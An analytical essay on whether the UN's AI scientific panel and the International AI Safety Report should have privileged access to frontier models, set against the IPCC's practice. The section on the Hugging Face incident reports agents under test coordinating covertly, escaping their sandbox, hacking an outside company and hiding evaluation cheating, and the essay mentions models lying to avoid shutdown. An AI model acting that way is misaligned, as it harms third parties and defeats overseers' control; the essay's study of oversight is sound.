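# Should international scientific assessment bodies have privileged access to frontier AI models?

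## What are the international scientific bodies for AI, and what counts as access?

An assessment body is a group of experts whom governments appoint to judge and summarise the scientific evidence on a subject. Two such bodies cover artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is strictly speaking a publication, which a chair, a team of writers and a panel of country nominees produce. It began at a summit the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

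Both bodies write about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of these. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in its preliminary report, attributed 91% of notable new models in 2025 to the private sector and observed that private firms therefore make many of the decisions about model access. An ordinary customer can ask a model questions and read its replies. Privileged access is anything more than that, such as a version of the model with its safety filters off, or the company's own test records. Neither body has a right to such access, and both work mainly from what others have published. Whether that should change depends partly on the job governments gave them.

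### The UN Panel

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included creating a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established the Panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties at which the Panel presents its findings.

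The Panel must issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It owes the Assembly one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the Panel may tell governments that a type of safeguard often fails but may not tell them to ban products that use it. The mandate covers only non-military AI, and the Panel has therefore left aside chemical and biological misuse where it touches the military domain. This suggests that some of the most sensitive tests of frontier models would fall near or outside the limits of its mandate.

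The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity rather than for a government or an employer. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends candidates and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The first 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, but according to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together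 in 2026* (2026), the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

The Panel's members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers seven domains, including health, education, the economy, human rights and child safety. Much of that work would need no special access. In its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, the Panel instead assessed an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second brief, which Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarised on 23 November, covered how countries can build AI capacity without building frontier models. The next annual report is due for the second Global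 Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Resolution 79/325 does not give the Panel a right to access models, data or company records. The Panel may consult informally with external experts, which would let members talk to people who test models. The Assembly also encouraged the private sector, among others, to support the Panel through voluntary contributions, provided these are public. A company could perhaps offer model access as such a contribution, but nothing obliges it to.

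The words "existing research" are the larger obstacle. They cover tests that others have run and published, but not tests that the Panel runs itself. Raw results that a company gives the Panel to re-analyse are a borderline case, though a generous reading of "analysing" could probably include them. The text does not settle the question, perhaps deliberately. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on fuller operating principles and so adopted a vague resolution, which does not even specify how the Panel should set its rules of procedure. That leaves the members some room to devise their own working methods. The Assembly may also revisit the terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

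### The Safety Report

The chair's statement at Bletchley, which appears in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), said of the Safety Report that "rather than producing new material, it will summarise the best of existing research". Britain commissioned Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN Panel, to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

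The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lays out the rules in a short set of principles and procedures. The chair makes the final decisions on scope, writers, and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and dissenters may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. They may use high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, and they must disclose their sources.

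The Safety Report differs from the UN Panel in that governments choose its advisory panel. The July 2025 membership list, on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages, has places for 30 nations, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Many nominees are serving officials. The American nominee, for example, was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) omits the United States from its list of nominating countries, though it does not present that list as complete. The nominees only advise. A separate team of more than 30 people writes the report and, together with the chair, has full discretion over its content.

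The UK AI Security Institute runs the Safety Report's secretariat jointly with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The British institute is also an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests models it did not build, and it has tested frontier models before their release. So one part of the institute helps to produce the Safety Report while another has the sort of access that the report's writers lack. The published procedures do not connect these two roles. They limit the secretariat to recruiting, convening meetings, collating comments and advising on presentation. In the notice that accompanied the first full edition, the UK government (2025) undertook to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for it.

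The procedures give no right of access to models or data. They require the process to be open "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues", so the drafters expected some confidential material to come up, but the phrase protects that material and gives nobody a right to see it. The British government wrote the detailed rules for the first report and called for a review before later ones, which makes them easier to amend than a General Assembly resolution. Developers can comment to the writers by reviewing drafts, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did for the 2026 edition, but this review gives the writers no right to see the companies' models.

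Access to frontier models would probably matter more to the Safety Report than to the UN Panel. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN Panel's broader work. But it would be hard to treat the two separately, because several people have had roles in both. Besides Bengio, the UN Panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another member, was India's nominee to the report's advisory panel, and Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee.

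### Assessment, research and audit

Both mandates describe assessment, which discussions of access tend to conflate with research and auditing. An assessor weighs existing evidence, judging how strong it is, where experts agree, and what is missing. A researcher produces new evidence, for instance by running an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An auditor checks whether a particular company has followed a particular rule. An audit requires a standard to check against and access to the company's records, and it is of little use unless failure has consequences for the company.

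The Hugging Face incident shows the difference between assessment, research and audit. The UN Panel's brief was an assessment, which placed the incident in the context of wider research on AI agents that pursue goals nobody gave them. The inquiry that OpenAI arranged with two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, was closer to research, since they were to examine the agents' behaviour for themselves. It was not an audit, which would have checked whether OpenAI had broken a law, a contract or its own published safety policy. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR made clear that its review would be short and would answer a specific set of questions, not comprehensively investigate root causes.

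The distinction between assessment and research blurs in practice. Assessors routinely recalculate, re-plot and compare data. For example, the UN Panel's preliminary report includes a chart of benchmark scores that the Panel adapted from the research group Epoch AI's data, without running an experiment. The distinction becomes clear once a body decides what to test, runs the test and then has to judge its own result alongside everyone else's.

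Audit is further from both mandates. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve, and found that most such risk management remains voluntary. Neither the General Assembly nor the Bletchley governments asked these scientists to check whether companies do what they promise in those frameworks, though someone might reasonably want an independent check.

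### The kinds of access

"Access" covers at least eight arrangements, which differ greatly in what a scientist could learn and what a company would have to give up.

The shallowest form of access is use of the public product. The UN Panel's preliminary report cited a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A panel member who speaks Tigrinya could use an ordinary account to check whether a current chatbot makes the same mistake.

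Black-box access lets someone only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Customers already have this. It becomes privileged when the company reduces the model's safeguards, the filters and trained refusals that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. If a tester asks the public version how to grow a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, the tester learns that the refusal held on that occasion, but very little about how much relevant knowledge the model contains. With the safeguards reduced, the tester can examine that knowledge directly. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The public versions of the models that most need this test are therefore the least likely to answer.

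Reasoning traces are the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, and companies may show customers only a summary of them. A tester with the full trace could check whether the model remarked that the task seemed to be a test. The UN Panel called such traces promising but cautioned that they help only if they are legible and faithful to the reasoning that produced the answer. Logs are stored records of past sessions. An investigator would need them to work out what the agents did at Hugging Face, because a new prompt cannot replay the event.

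Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples the tester picks. A tester might train a copy on a few hundred harmful questions with compliant answers, and count how many it takes before the model stops refusing. White-box access goes deeper, to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it runs. The UN Panel gives the example of a tool that needs this access, a classifier, which is a small program that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model is being honest. The Panel added that independent scientists can assess such a tool on closed models only if trusted evaluation organisations get deeper access.

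The qualification about closed models matters because anyone can download, run and inspect an open-weight model. Fine-tuning one or studying it with white-box methods requires computing power and skilled staff, but not the developer's permission. The obstacle for either body would be its mandate.

Access to unreleased models concerns when a body can examine a model, and it can be combined with any depth of inspection. The simplest case is a test in the weeks before launch, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. The UN Panel noted that leading developers have begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed their own risk thresholds. A body with only a customer account cannot test a model that the company has decided not to sell.

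Two kinds of access do not involve interacting with a model. The first is access to internal documents, such as the full test results behind a one-line claim in a system card, the document in which a company describes a new model and the tests it ran. The second is access to aggregated usage data, which show how people use a model without exposing anyone's conversation. One reported finding of this kind is that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. The UN Panel pointed out that developers have no common standard for producing such figures while protecting privacy, and that the makers of downloadable models may be unable to see how their models are used at all.

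Whether scientists should have access therefore depends on which body wants which kind of access, and for which purpose. A government might sensibly support a request from the UN Panel for usage data to assess how people in different countries use chatbots for medical advice. The same government might refuse to let the Safety Report's writers inspect the weights of an unreleased model to run their own tests for deception, or might prefer that they commission the tests from an outside evaluator that already has access.

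## What evidence do they use now, and what does it leave out?

Both bodies rely on other people's documents. How much this matters depends on who wrote them, which varies a good deal by subject.

### How evidence gets into the reports

The Safety Report can use good sources that haven't been peer reviewed. These include grey literature, which means reports and documents issued outside peer-reviewed journals, such as company system cards. A system card is therefore admitted on much the same terms as a university preprint. But the writers must disclose their sources, which probably keeps some evidence out. If a company described an unpublished result to them in confidence, they could hardly base a claim on it, because readers would have no source to look up.

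Reviewers of the drafts can add information that the published record lacks. Someone from Anthropic or OpenAI can correct a mistake about the company's own model that no outsider would notice. The same reviewer can also withhold a test result that the company has not released, and the writers could not tell. The writers face a similar limit with the UK AI Security Institute, even though it has a part in the secretariat. They can cite whatever it publishes about its own tests of models, but the procedures give them no access to the rest.

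The UN Panel's members had full discretion over what went into their July report. Its more than 380 references include journal articles, preprints, company announcements, a public leaderboard and a Reuters story. At the launch on 1 July, of which the United Nations published an automatic transcript, Maria Ressa said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and the most negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on". (The report's disclaimer is a little weaker, claiming a broad consensus in which no member need endorse every point.)

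In the passages on frontier models, the negotiation did not always favour findings that several groups had repeated over findings that one company had announced a few weeks earlier, though one would expect it to.

### Who produced the evidence

The July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a long box on the cyber capabilities of frontier models, chiefly Anthropic's Mythos. The panel described how preview models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which processes video. Automated tools had run the faulty FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the flaw. Neither finding has its own reference, and the box's reference for the wider programme is Anthropic's announcement of it. The findings are therefore almost certainly developer-reported evidence, meaning results that a company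 produced or released about its own model.

Both programs are open source, so a competent engineer outside the company can confirm that the flaws existed. But the code doesn't show whether the model worked "autonomously", how many attempts failed, or how much help the company's staff gave. Those details matter more to a government that wants to know what an unskilled attacker could do with the model.

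The same box has a figure from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla made roughly 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after its engineers began using advanced models. This is useful corroboration because Mozilla did not build Mythos and was counting its own fixes. But the article the Panel cites describes work with the preview version of Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, so Mozilla could corroborate the company's claims only because it had privileged access.

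A third item in the box mixes academic and company work. It gives scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce known security flaws across 1,507 tasks. The best preview models scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for the previous generation. The Panel gives no source for these scores, but few people outside the developer could have run the test on a restricted model.

The Panel relied on METR, an outside evaluator, for its claim that AI agents are managing longer tasks. METR measures a task by how long a human expert would take to complete it, then finds the length of task that a model can complete by itself. According to the Panel, this length has been doubling every four to seven months. The Panel's chart, adapted from Epoch AI, shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. METR scores the models itself, so the results don't rely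 on developers' own reports, but it can only test models it can access.

The headline test scores come from more mixed sources. The Panel reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel took this figure from a leaderboard run by Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. Scores on two other tests came from Epoch AI, which does not build frontier models. The chart that combines all three tests plots the "best published score", which may be one that a developer measured and announced. Readers can't tell this from the chart, because the only name under it is Epoch AI's.

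The Panel supports one of the report's most serious safety claims, that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down, with a review of AI deception that Park and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. Unlike most company announcements, the review went through a journal. But it is two years older than the report and predates nearly all the models the report discusses, so it cannot by itself support the Panel's statement that deception is "increasingly observed in practice".

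Peer-reviewed evidence can also depend on companies. The finding that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health comes from a study in the journal *Nature Health*. Producing that figure required counting real conversations, which normally only the company that runs the chatbot stores. The study's title also refers to a single chatbot, whereas the Panel wrote about chatbot conversations in general.

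This is a small sample of claims, and I would not put a percentage on it — the pattern is nonetheless fairly consistent. 

The newest evidence about the most capable models comes from the companies that built them, and academic evidence tends to appear after the models it describes have been replaced. Evidence from outside evaluators falls somewhere between the two. The rest of the report depends much less on developers. Its section on education, for example, draws on a randomised trial of AI tutoring with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, and its section on jobs uses Danish employment data.

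### Relying on evidence the Panel distrusts

The UN Panel wrote that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", apart from some legally required disclosures. Unlike medicines and aircraft, AI models do not go through standardised assessment by third parties, and the Panel concluded that assurance of their safety therefore depends largely on the goodwill of developers.

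This passage cites the 2026 Safety Report, which is a reasonable source. But Bengio had a role in both documents, so a government that reads them should not count them as independent confirmations.

Tucker, Dignum and their co-authors have objected that the July report relies on developer evidence that the Panel itself distrusts. The objection seems right about the box on Mythos. The Panel warned in one chapter that companies choose what outsiders see, but in another it stated as fact that Mythos had found flaws, without telling readers that the account came from Anthropic. The objection is much weaker for the chapters on health, education and employment, where most of the evidence comes from sources other than developers.

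Leaving Mythos out would have been worse. Governments needed to know about a model that could find old flaws in widely used software, and there was little other evidence to give them. The Panel describes its report as "the best available evidence at the time of publication", which is a fair defence of including the claims but not of how it worded them. It could have marked each claim about a frontier model as coming from a developer, an outside evaluator or an academic, which would have added a few words per claim and required no access to the models.

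Such labels would also discourage overstatement by others. In a United Nations release about the report, Amandeep Gill said the realities it describes are "independently verified". He was talking mainly about who benefits from AI, and the Panel could draw on many separate studies of that question. But the Panel only read about the Mythos tests and did not repeat them, so it did not verify those results in any ordinary sense.

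### The evidence dilemma and the time lag

This leaves governments in what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make sound decisions about AI, but by the time good evidence exists, it may be too late for those decisions to make much difference. Ressa told reporters that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it.

Evidence can be late for at least two reasons, and access would help with only one of them. It would not help when the effects have not happened yet or researchers have not had time to measure them. Bengio said at the United Nations briefing that studies of AI and jobs take one or two years, during which the models keep improving. The results so far conflict. The July report cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young American workers in exposed occupations, but near-zero effects in Denmark. Neither company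 files nor model testing would resolve this conflict.

In other cases the evidence exists, but only inside a company. Access could shorten the delay if someone knew what to look for.

The Panel's timetable added to the delay. The General Assembly appointed the members in February, and Ressa said they wrote the report in "about a month and a half", using figures that ran through May. The newest figures were therefore about a month old at publication and will be about a year old when the next annual report is due, although the Panel plans updates and thematic briefs in the meantime.

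Six weeks is very little time to check a report this broad, and there are small signs of haste. The Panel calls the rise in Firefox fixes a 1,000% surge, but going from 30 to 423 is an increase of about 1,300%. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60% and a base year of 1940. Neither slip changes a conclusion, but they suggest that the Panel would have struggled to run or even supervise its own tests on the same schedule.

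### The Hugging Face incident

While the members were writing, evidence directly relevant to their chapter on AI agents was building up inside OpenAI. The July report described the risks of interactions among many agents as poorly understood. By then, agents at OpenAI had already started to communicate in ways nobody had planned.

OpenAI later published a technical report on what happened. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had disabled some safeguards so the tests would show the models' full abilities. In May the agents began to pass messages through Artifactory, a software storage tool that OpenAI ran internally. In early July they compromised the tool and caused an outage. They then left the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the tool, reached the internet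 and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, this went on for two months without anyone realising what the agents were doing. If so, a request for OpenAI's documents in June would have turned up nothing, and someone would have had to search the logs to find it.

The Panel's thematic brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel did not collect any of this evidence itself.

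The brief relies mostly on OpenAI for the weeks before the attack. The company's 38-page report covers the whole two months. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor, goes deeper but covers a much shorter period. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, limited it to the week in which the agents attacked Hugging Face, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The Panel's statement that agents were evading network restrictions from May onwards therefore rests largely on OpenAI's account of its own restrictions failing.

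The detail about how the agents worked together comes from METR. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* highlighted the finding that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group. METR used AI models to help with its analysis, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that these models were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. He called the analysis "very credulous". The researchers evidently noticed the problem, but without the messages, the Panel cannot tell whether they caught every instance.

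The Panel could not check other parts of the story either. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to the research model, which it has kept internal, so no outsider with a customer account can try to reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI also says that the guardrails in its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This may well be true, and it greatly affects how worried the public should be. To check it, someone would need to run those guardrails on the records of the incident, and OpenAI holds both.

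The Panel and OpenAI also interpret the agents' behaviour differently. OpenAI calls it an unintended by-product of models trying to solve the tests. The Panel, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, wrote that the agents "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned", namely cheating on the evaluation, and went to extreme lengths to hide it. Both descriptions fit the published facts but point to different remedies. Better security should prevent most repetitions if the main failure was an insecure sandbox, but a more capable agent might get around it if training taught the agents to cheat and conceal.

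The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), includes both explanations, with neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and current training methods as the graver concern. Bengio added that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is only partly right. The systems the agents broke into were real, but the agents began in a test environment with some safeguards off. The incident alone does not show how the same models would behave in ordinary use, so the graver concern depends on the wider research on misaligned agents. The Panel was careful not to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

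Even with these limits, the brief supports the present arrangement. The Panel published it less than four weeks after METR and OpenAI released their reports on 26 August, as an advance unedited version that it can replace as evidence improves. Most of the delay since May came before the Panel had any reports to read. But the brief would have contained much less if OpenAI had refused to give METR and Redwood access, and the Panel's mandate would not have allowed it to insist on that access.

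### What the co-chairs said about access

At the July briefing, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before their release. Bengio answered that the Panel does not make recommendations. This restriction presumably also makes it awkward for members to ask for access, even if they want it.

Ressa came closer to the subject in her last answer, when a journalist from Rappler, the news site she runs, asked what would help fill the gaps in evidence on the economy, jobs and the environment. She replied that the gaps are "about access and standards", and that outsiders get only what developers choose to share about how their systems behave in the real world. She suggested giving official statisticians and independent evaluators access that protects users' privacy. She also wanted common standards for reporting energy and water use,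 and the capacity to do such measurement in more countries.

Ressa did not ask for access for the Panel, and Bengio answered the same question by calling attention to the need for more investment in research outside the leading companies. The July report does not ask for access for the Panel either. It discusses access only for national statistical systems or trusted evaluation organisations. In September, after the brief came out, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage further, dpa-AFX reported. That could bring the Panel more information, but the experts and their employers would decide what to share.

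The Panel's list of evidence gaps suggests that this emphasis on other people's access is mostly sensible. It names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, offering them as examples and not as a complete list:

- the economy as a whole
- jobs
- chemical and biological misuse
- the environment
- the AI supply chain
- whether governance measures work
- the effects of AI on individuals and societies

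Direct testing of a frontier model would do little for most of these. Company records could do more, since usage data would help economists see which tasks people hand over to AI, and figures from data centres would allow a proper comparison of energy and water use. Direct testing would most clearly help with chemical and biological misuse. The Panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Tests on models with reduced safeguards would bear directly on that question, although part of the subject lies outside the Panel's non-military mandate.

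## Does the IPCC show that published literature is enough?

People who want an international scientific body for AI usually have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. The UN established it in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), its assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades. The IPCC did this without running climate models or taking temperature readings itself. If climate scientists could inform governments by reviewing published research, perhaps AI scientists can too, without the UN Panel or the Safety Report needing special access to AI models.

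The IPCC's record supports part of this argument. But its rules on unpublished evidence are looser than the argument implies, and climate scientists have far more open data than scientists who study frontier models.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC describes its role as "Assessing, not just reviewing (and we do not conduct research)" in slides for its *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026). It expresses its confidence in a finding in standard phrases, based on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees.

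Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013), member governments first agree on a report's outline. An elected bureau then picks the authors, mostly from nominees of governments and observer organisations. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review for at least six weeks and normally eight. Governments and experts then both review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have properly considered the comments. Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

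Governments return at the end to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists read, line by line. They only "accept" the long chapters it summarizes, which means they agree that the chapters are balanced and complete without debating each sentence. The authors remain responsible for the chapters.

For the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, the deadline for journals to accept a paper was roughly one to three months before the authors finished their final draft, according to the IPCC (2024). This deadline is fairly late, so most of the delay in an IPCC report comes from the other stages. The Sixth Assessment Report cited more than 66,000 sources, over 170 times as many as the UN Panel's July report.

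The IPCC's rules on grey literature are more permissive than its reputation suggests. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work, but they may use reports from governments, companies and research institutions if they check the quality themselves. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and results that scientists have shared privately are never acceptable.

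IPCC authors may use unpublished material if they justify including it and send a copy to the IPCC's support staff. The co-chairs must then show it to any reviewer who asks, and the secretariat keeps it after the report is published in case somebody alleges an error. So the IPCC does not hold that published literature is always enough. It requires that reviewers be able to read whatever the authors relied on. An AI company could meet that standard without publishing its full test results if it let reviewers read them. It would not be enough for an engineer to describe the results to an author over the phone.

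In other respects the IPCC's rules are stricter than the UN Panel's practice. The July report cites a Reuters story, which an IPCC author could not normally use as scientific evidence. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos is harder to classify, because it could count as an industry report or a blog post. If the Panel had followed the IPCC's rules and treated the announcement as a blog post, it would have had very little to tell governments about the model.

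### The case for copying it

A body that produces no data has no results of its own to defend. Suppose the UN Panel tested a model and found that it gave novices little help with making a pathogen, but a university team with a better method later found that it helped a great deal. The Panel would then have to judge between the team's work and its own, and governments would have reason to doubt its judgment, particularly if it favored its own result. If the Panel had only reviewed another group's test, it could change its conclusion with much less embarrassment.

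This protection is only partial. The ban on research mainly ensures that no particular result carries the IPCC's name. IPCC authors are still working scientists, and the literature they assess can include their own papers. The procedures address this conflict in places, for example by barring review editors from handling material they wrote.

Proposals for an IPCC-like body for AI have tended to keep the same separation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, suggested a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, and a separate AI Safety Project to conduct technical safety research. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), by Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues, favoured a broad UN-led assessment alongside a narrower, independent one on the risks of advanced AI. This is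 similar to the current division between the UN Panel and the Safety Report.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, drew on the IPCC to propose a role for NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. He separated the jobs of generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He considered the Safety Report the best synthesis available and wanted it to stick to synthesis. His scheme suits a body that only reads published literature, provided that someone else generates the evidence it needs, but he was not confident that anyone does. NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet he found that evidence on what people use AI models for remained "very minimal". More papers would probably not change this much, because the companies that run the models hold most of the usage records.

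Yoshua Bengio has given a different reason for the UN Panel's restraint. At the July briefing, an AFP journalist suggested to him that the IPCC had spent years describing the science of climate change and that "it didn't work". According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He gave the example of the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary, and said that people who had seen it advised the Panel to keep science and policy cleanly apart. Earlier in the briefing, he had said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence.

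So Bengio was using the IPCC partly as a warning. His argument has less to do with access than it might seem. He separates evidence from policy, and running a test is a way of gathering evidence, just as reading about one is. Someone could accept everything he said and still want the Panel to test models. To oppose testing, they would need the separate argument about a body defending its own results, or some reason to think that testing would draw the Panel into politics.

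*Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, supports his account of wrangling. It describes how governments have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main drivers of climate change. These disputes start with the outline and often return at later meetings. Neither AI body has copied the requirement for government approval.

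The AI bodies gave up some authority by not copying the IPCC's approval process. IPCC reports carry weight partly because every member state has approved them, so a government that later dislikes a sentence in the summary has to explain why its own delegates accepted it. A government that dislikes the UN Panel's report has no such approval to explain. The AI bodies therefore can't assume that reading the literature carefully will earn them the IPCC's standing. They probably depend more than the IPCC does on the strength of the evidence, and much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the developers.

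### Which differences matter for access?

Climate scientists work from an unusually open body of evidence, and no company owns the atmosphere or can stop them from studying it. Weather services, satellites and ocean instruments produce long public records. Modelling groups in many countries run the same agreed experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project and share the outputs, so outsiders can see where one group's model differs from the others.

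A handful of firms control the most capable AI models, replace them within months, and can withhold a model or the records of what it did. People who doubt the climate analogy often cite these facts together, but only some of them are reasons for privileged access. If every developer stopped improving its models for five years, academic researchers would catch up on anything that an ordinary account can reveal. They still could not examine the internal research model involved in the Hugging Face incident, read the agents' logs, or test a commercial model with its safeguards off.

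If developers instead released the weights of every model but brought out a new one each month, the assessment bodies would have trouble keeping up. But anyone with enough computing power could test the models without needing permission. This is roughly the situation with open-weight models today.

The case for access also depends on how many independent groups can check a result. If one climate group makes a mistake in its code, the others get a different answer and someone looks for the reason. For a closed frontier model, the developer may be the only party able to run the most revealing tests. A rival company's results are no substitute, because they concern a different model. If Google found that its own model rarely deceives its testers, for instance, that would be almost no evidence about a model at OpenAI. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's model could replicate the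 developer's tests.

Speed is a separate problem, and the IPCC's example doesn't help much with it. IPCC assessments come out every five to seven years. Even at the slowest rate the UN Panel reported, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double more than eight times in five years. The two main rounds of IPCC review together take at least 14 weeks, more than twice as long as the UN Panel spent writing its July report. The IPCC also has no good equivalent of the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, because its shorter format, the Technical Paper, may only use material already in IPCC reports or in the studies they relied on.

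Government control can slow assessments further. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that in early December 2026, IPCC members agreed on a budget for 2027 but again put off deciding when to publish the main parts of the Seventh Assessment Report. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want them finished by 2028, in time for that year's UN climate talks. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya, among others, want more time.

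Obstruction does not explain all of this. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, said in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Scientists in poorer countries may struggle to publish in time, or to take leave from their jobs for unpaid IPCC work. The UN Panel faces the same trade-off between speed and inclusiveness when it writes a report in six weeks. Access to models would not ease that trade-off, and might make it worse if members also had to supervise tests.

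Privileged access would give an assessment body some evidence sooner if it let the body see models before their release, or results before the company published them. But most of the UN Panel's gain in speed over the IPCC has come from dropping government approval and issuing short briefs, neither of which required anything from the developers.

Climate scientists also have established methods for turning observations into projections. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the best methods for estimating societal risk. Neither access nor speed would fix this difference. The paper drew on a workshop with 22 experts and focused on AI-enabled cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and some forms of loss of control.

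Part of the trouble, they explained, is that the classic methods come from fields such as nuclear power. An engineer analysing a reactor starts from a specific failure, such as core damage, works back through the valve faults, pump faults and human errors that could combine to cause it, and estimates the probability of each. Nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose model, because people use it for almost anything. Even with perfect access, an assessment body might learn precisely how often a model completes a dangerous task in a test and still have no agreed way to estimate how likely a real attack is.

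Jackson and colleagues argued that progress will depend on combining better modelling with independent evaluation, "transparent and tiered disclosure", and institutions that can maintain and update the risk models over time. Tiered disclosure presumably means that some people would see more than the general public. If they are right, an AI version of the IPCC would need better information as well as good readers, although it would not have to produce that information itself.

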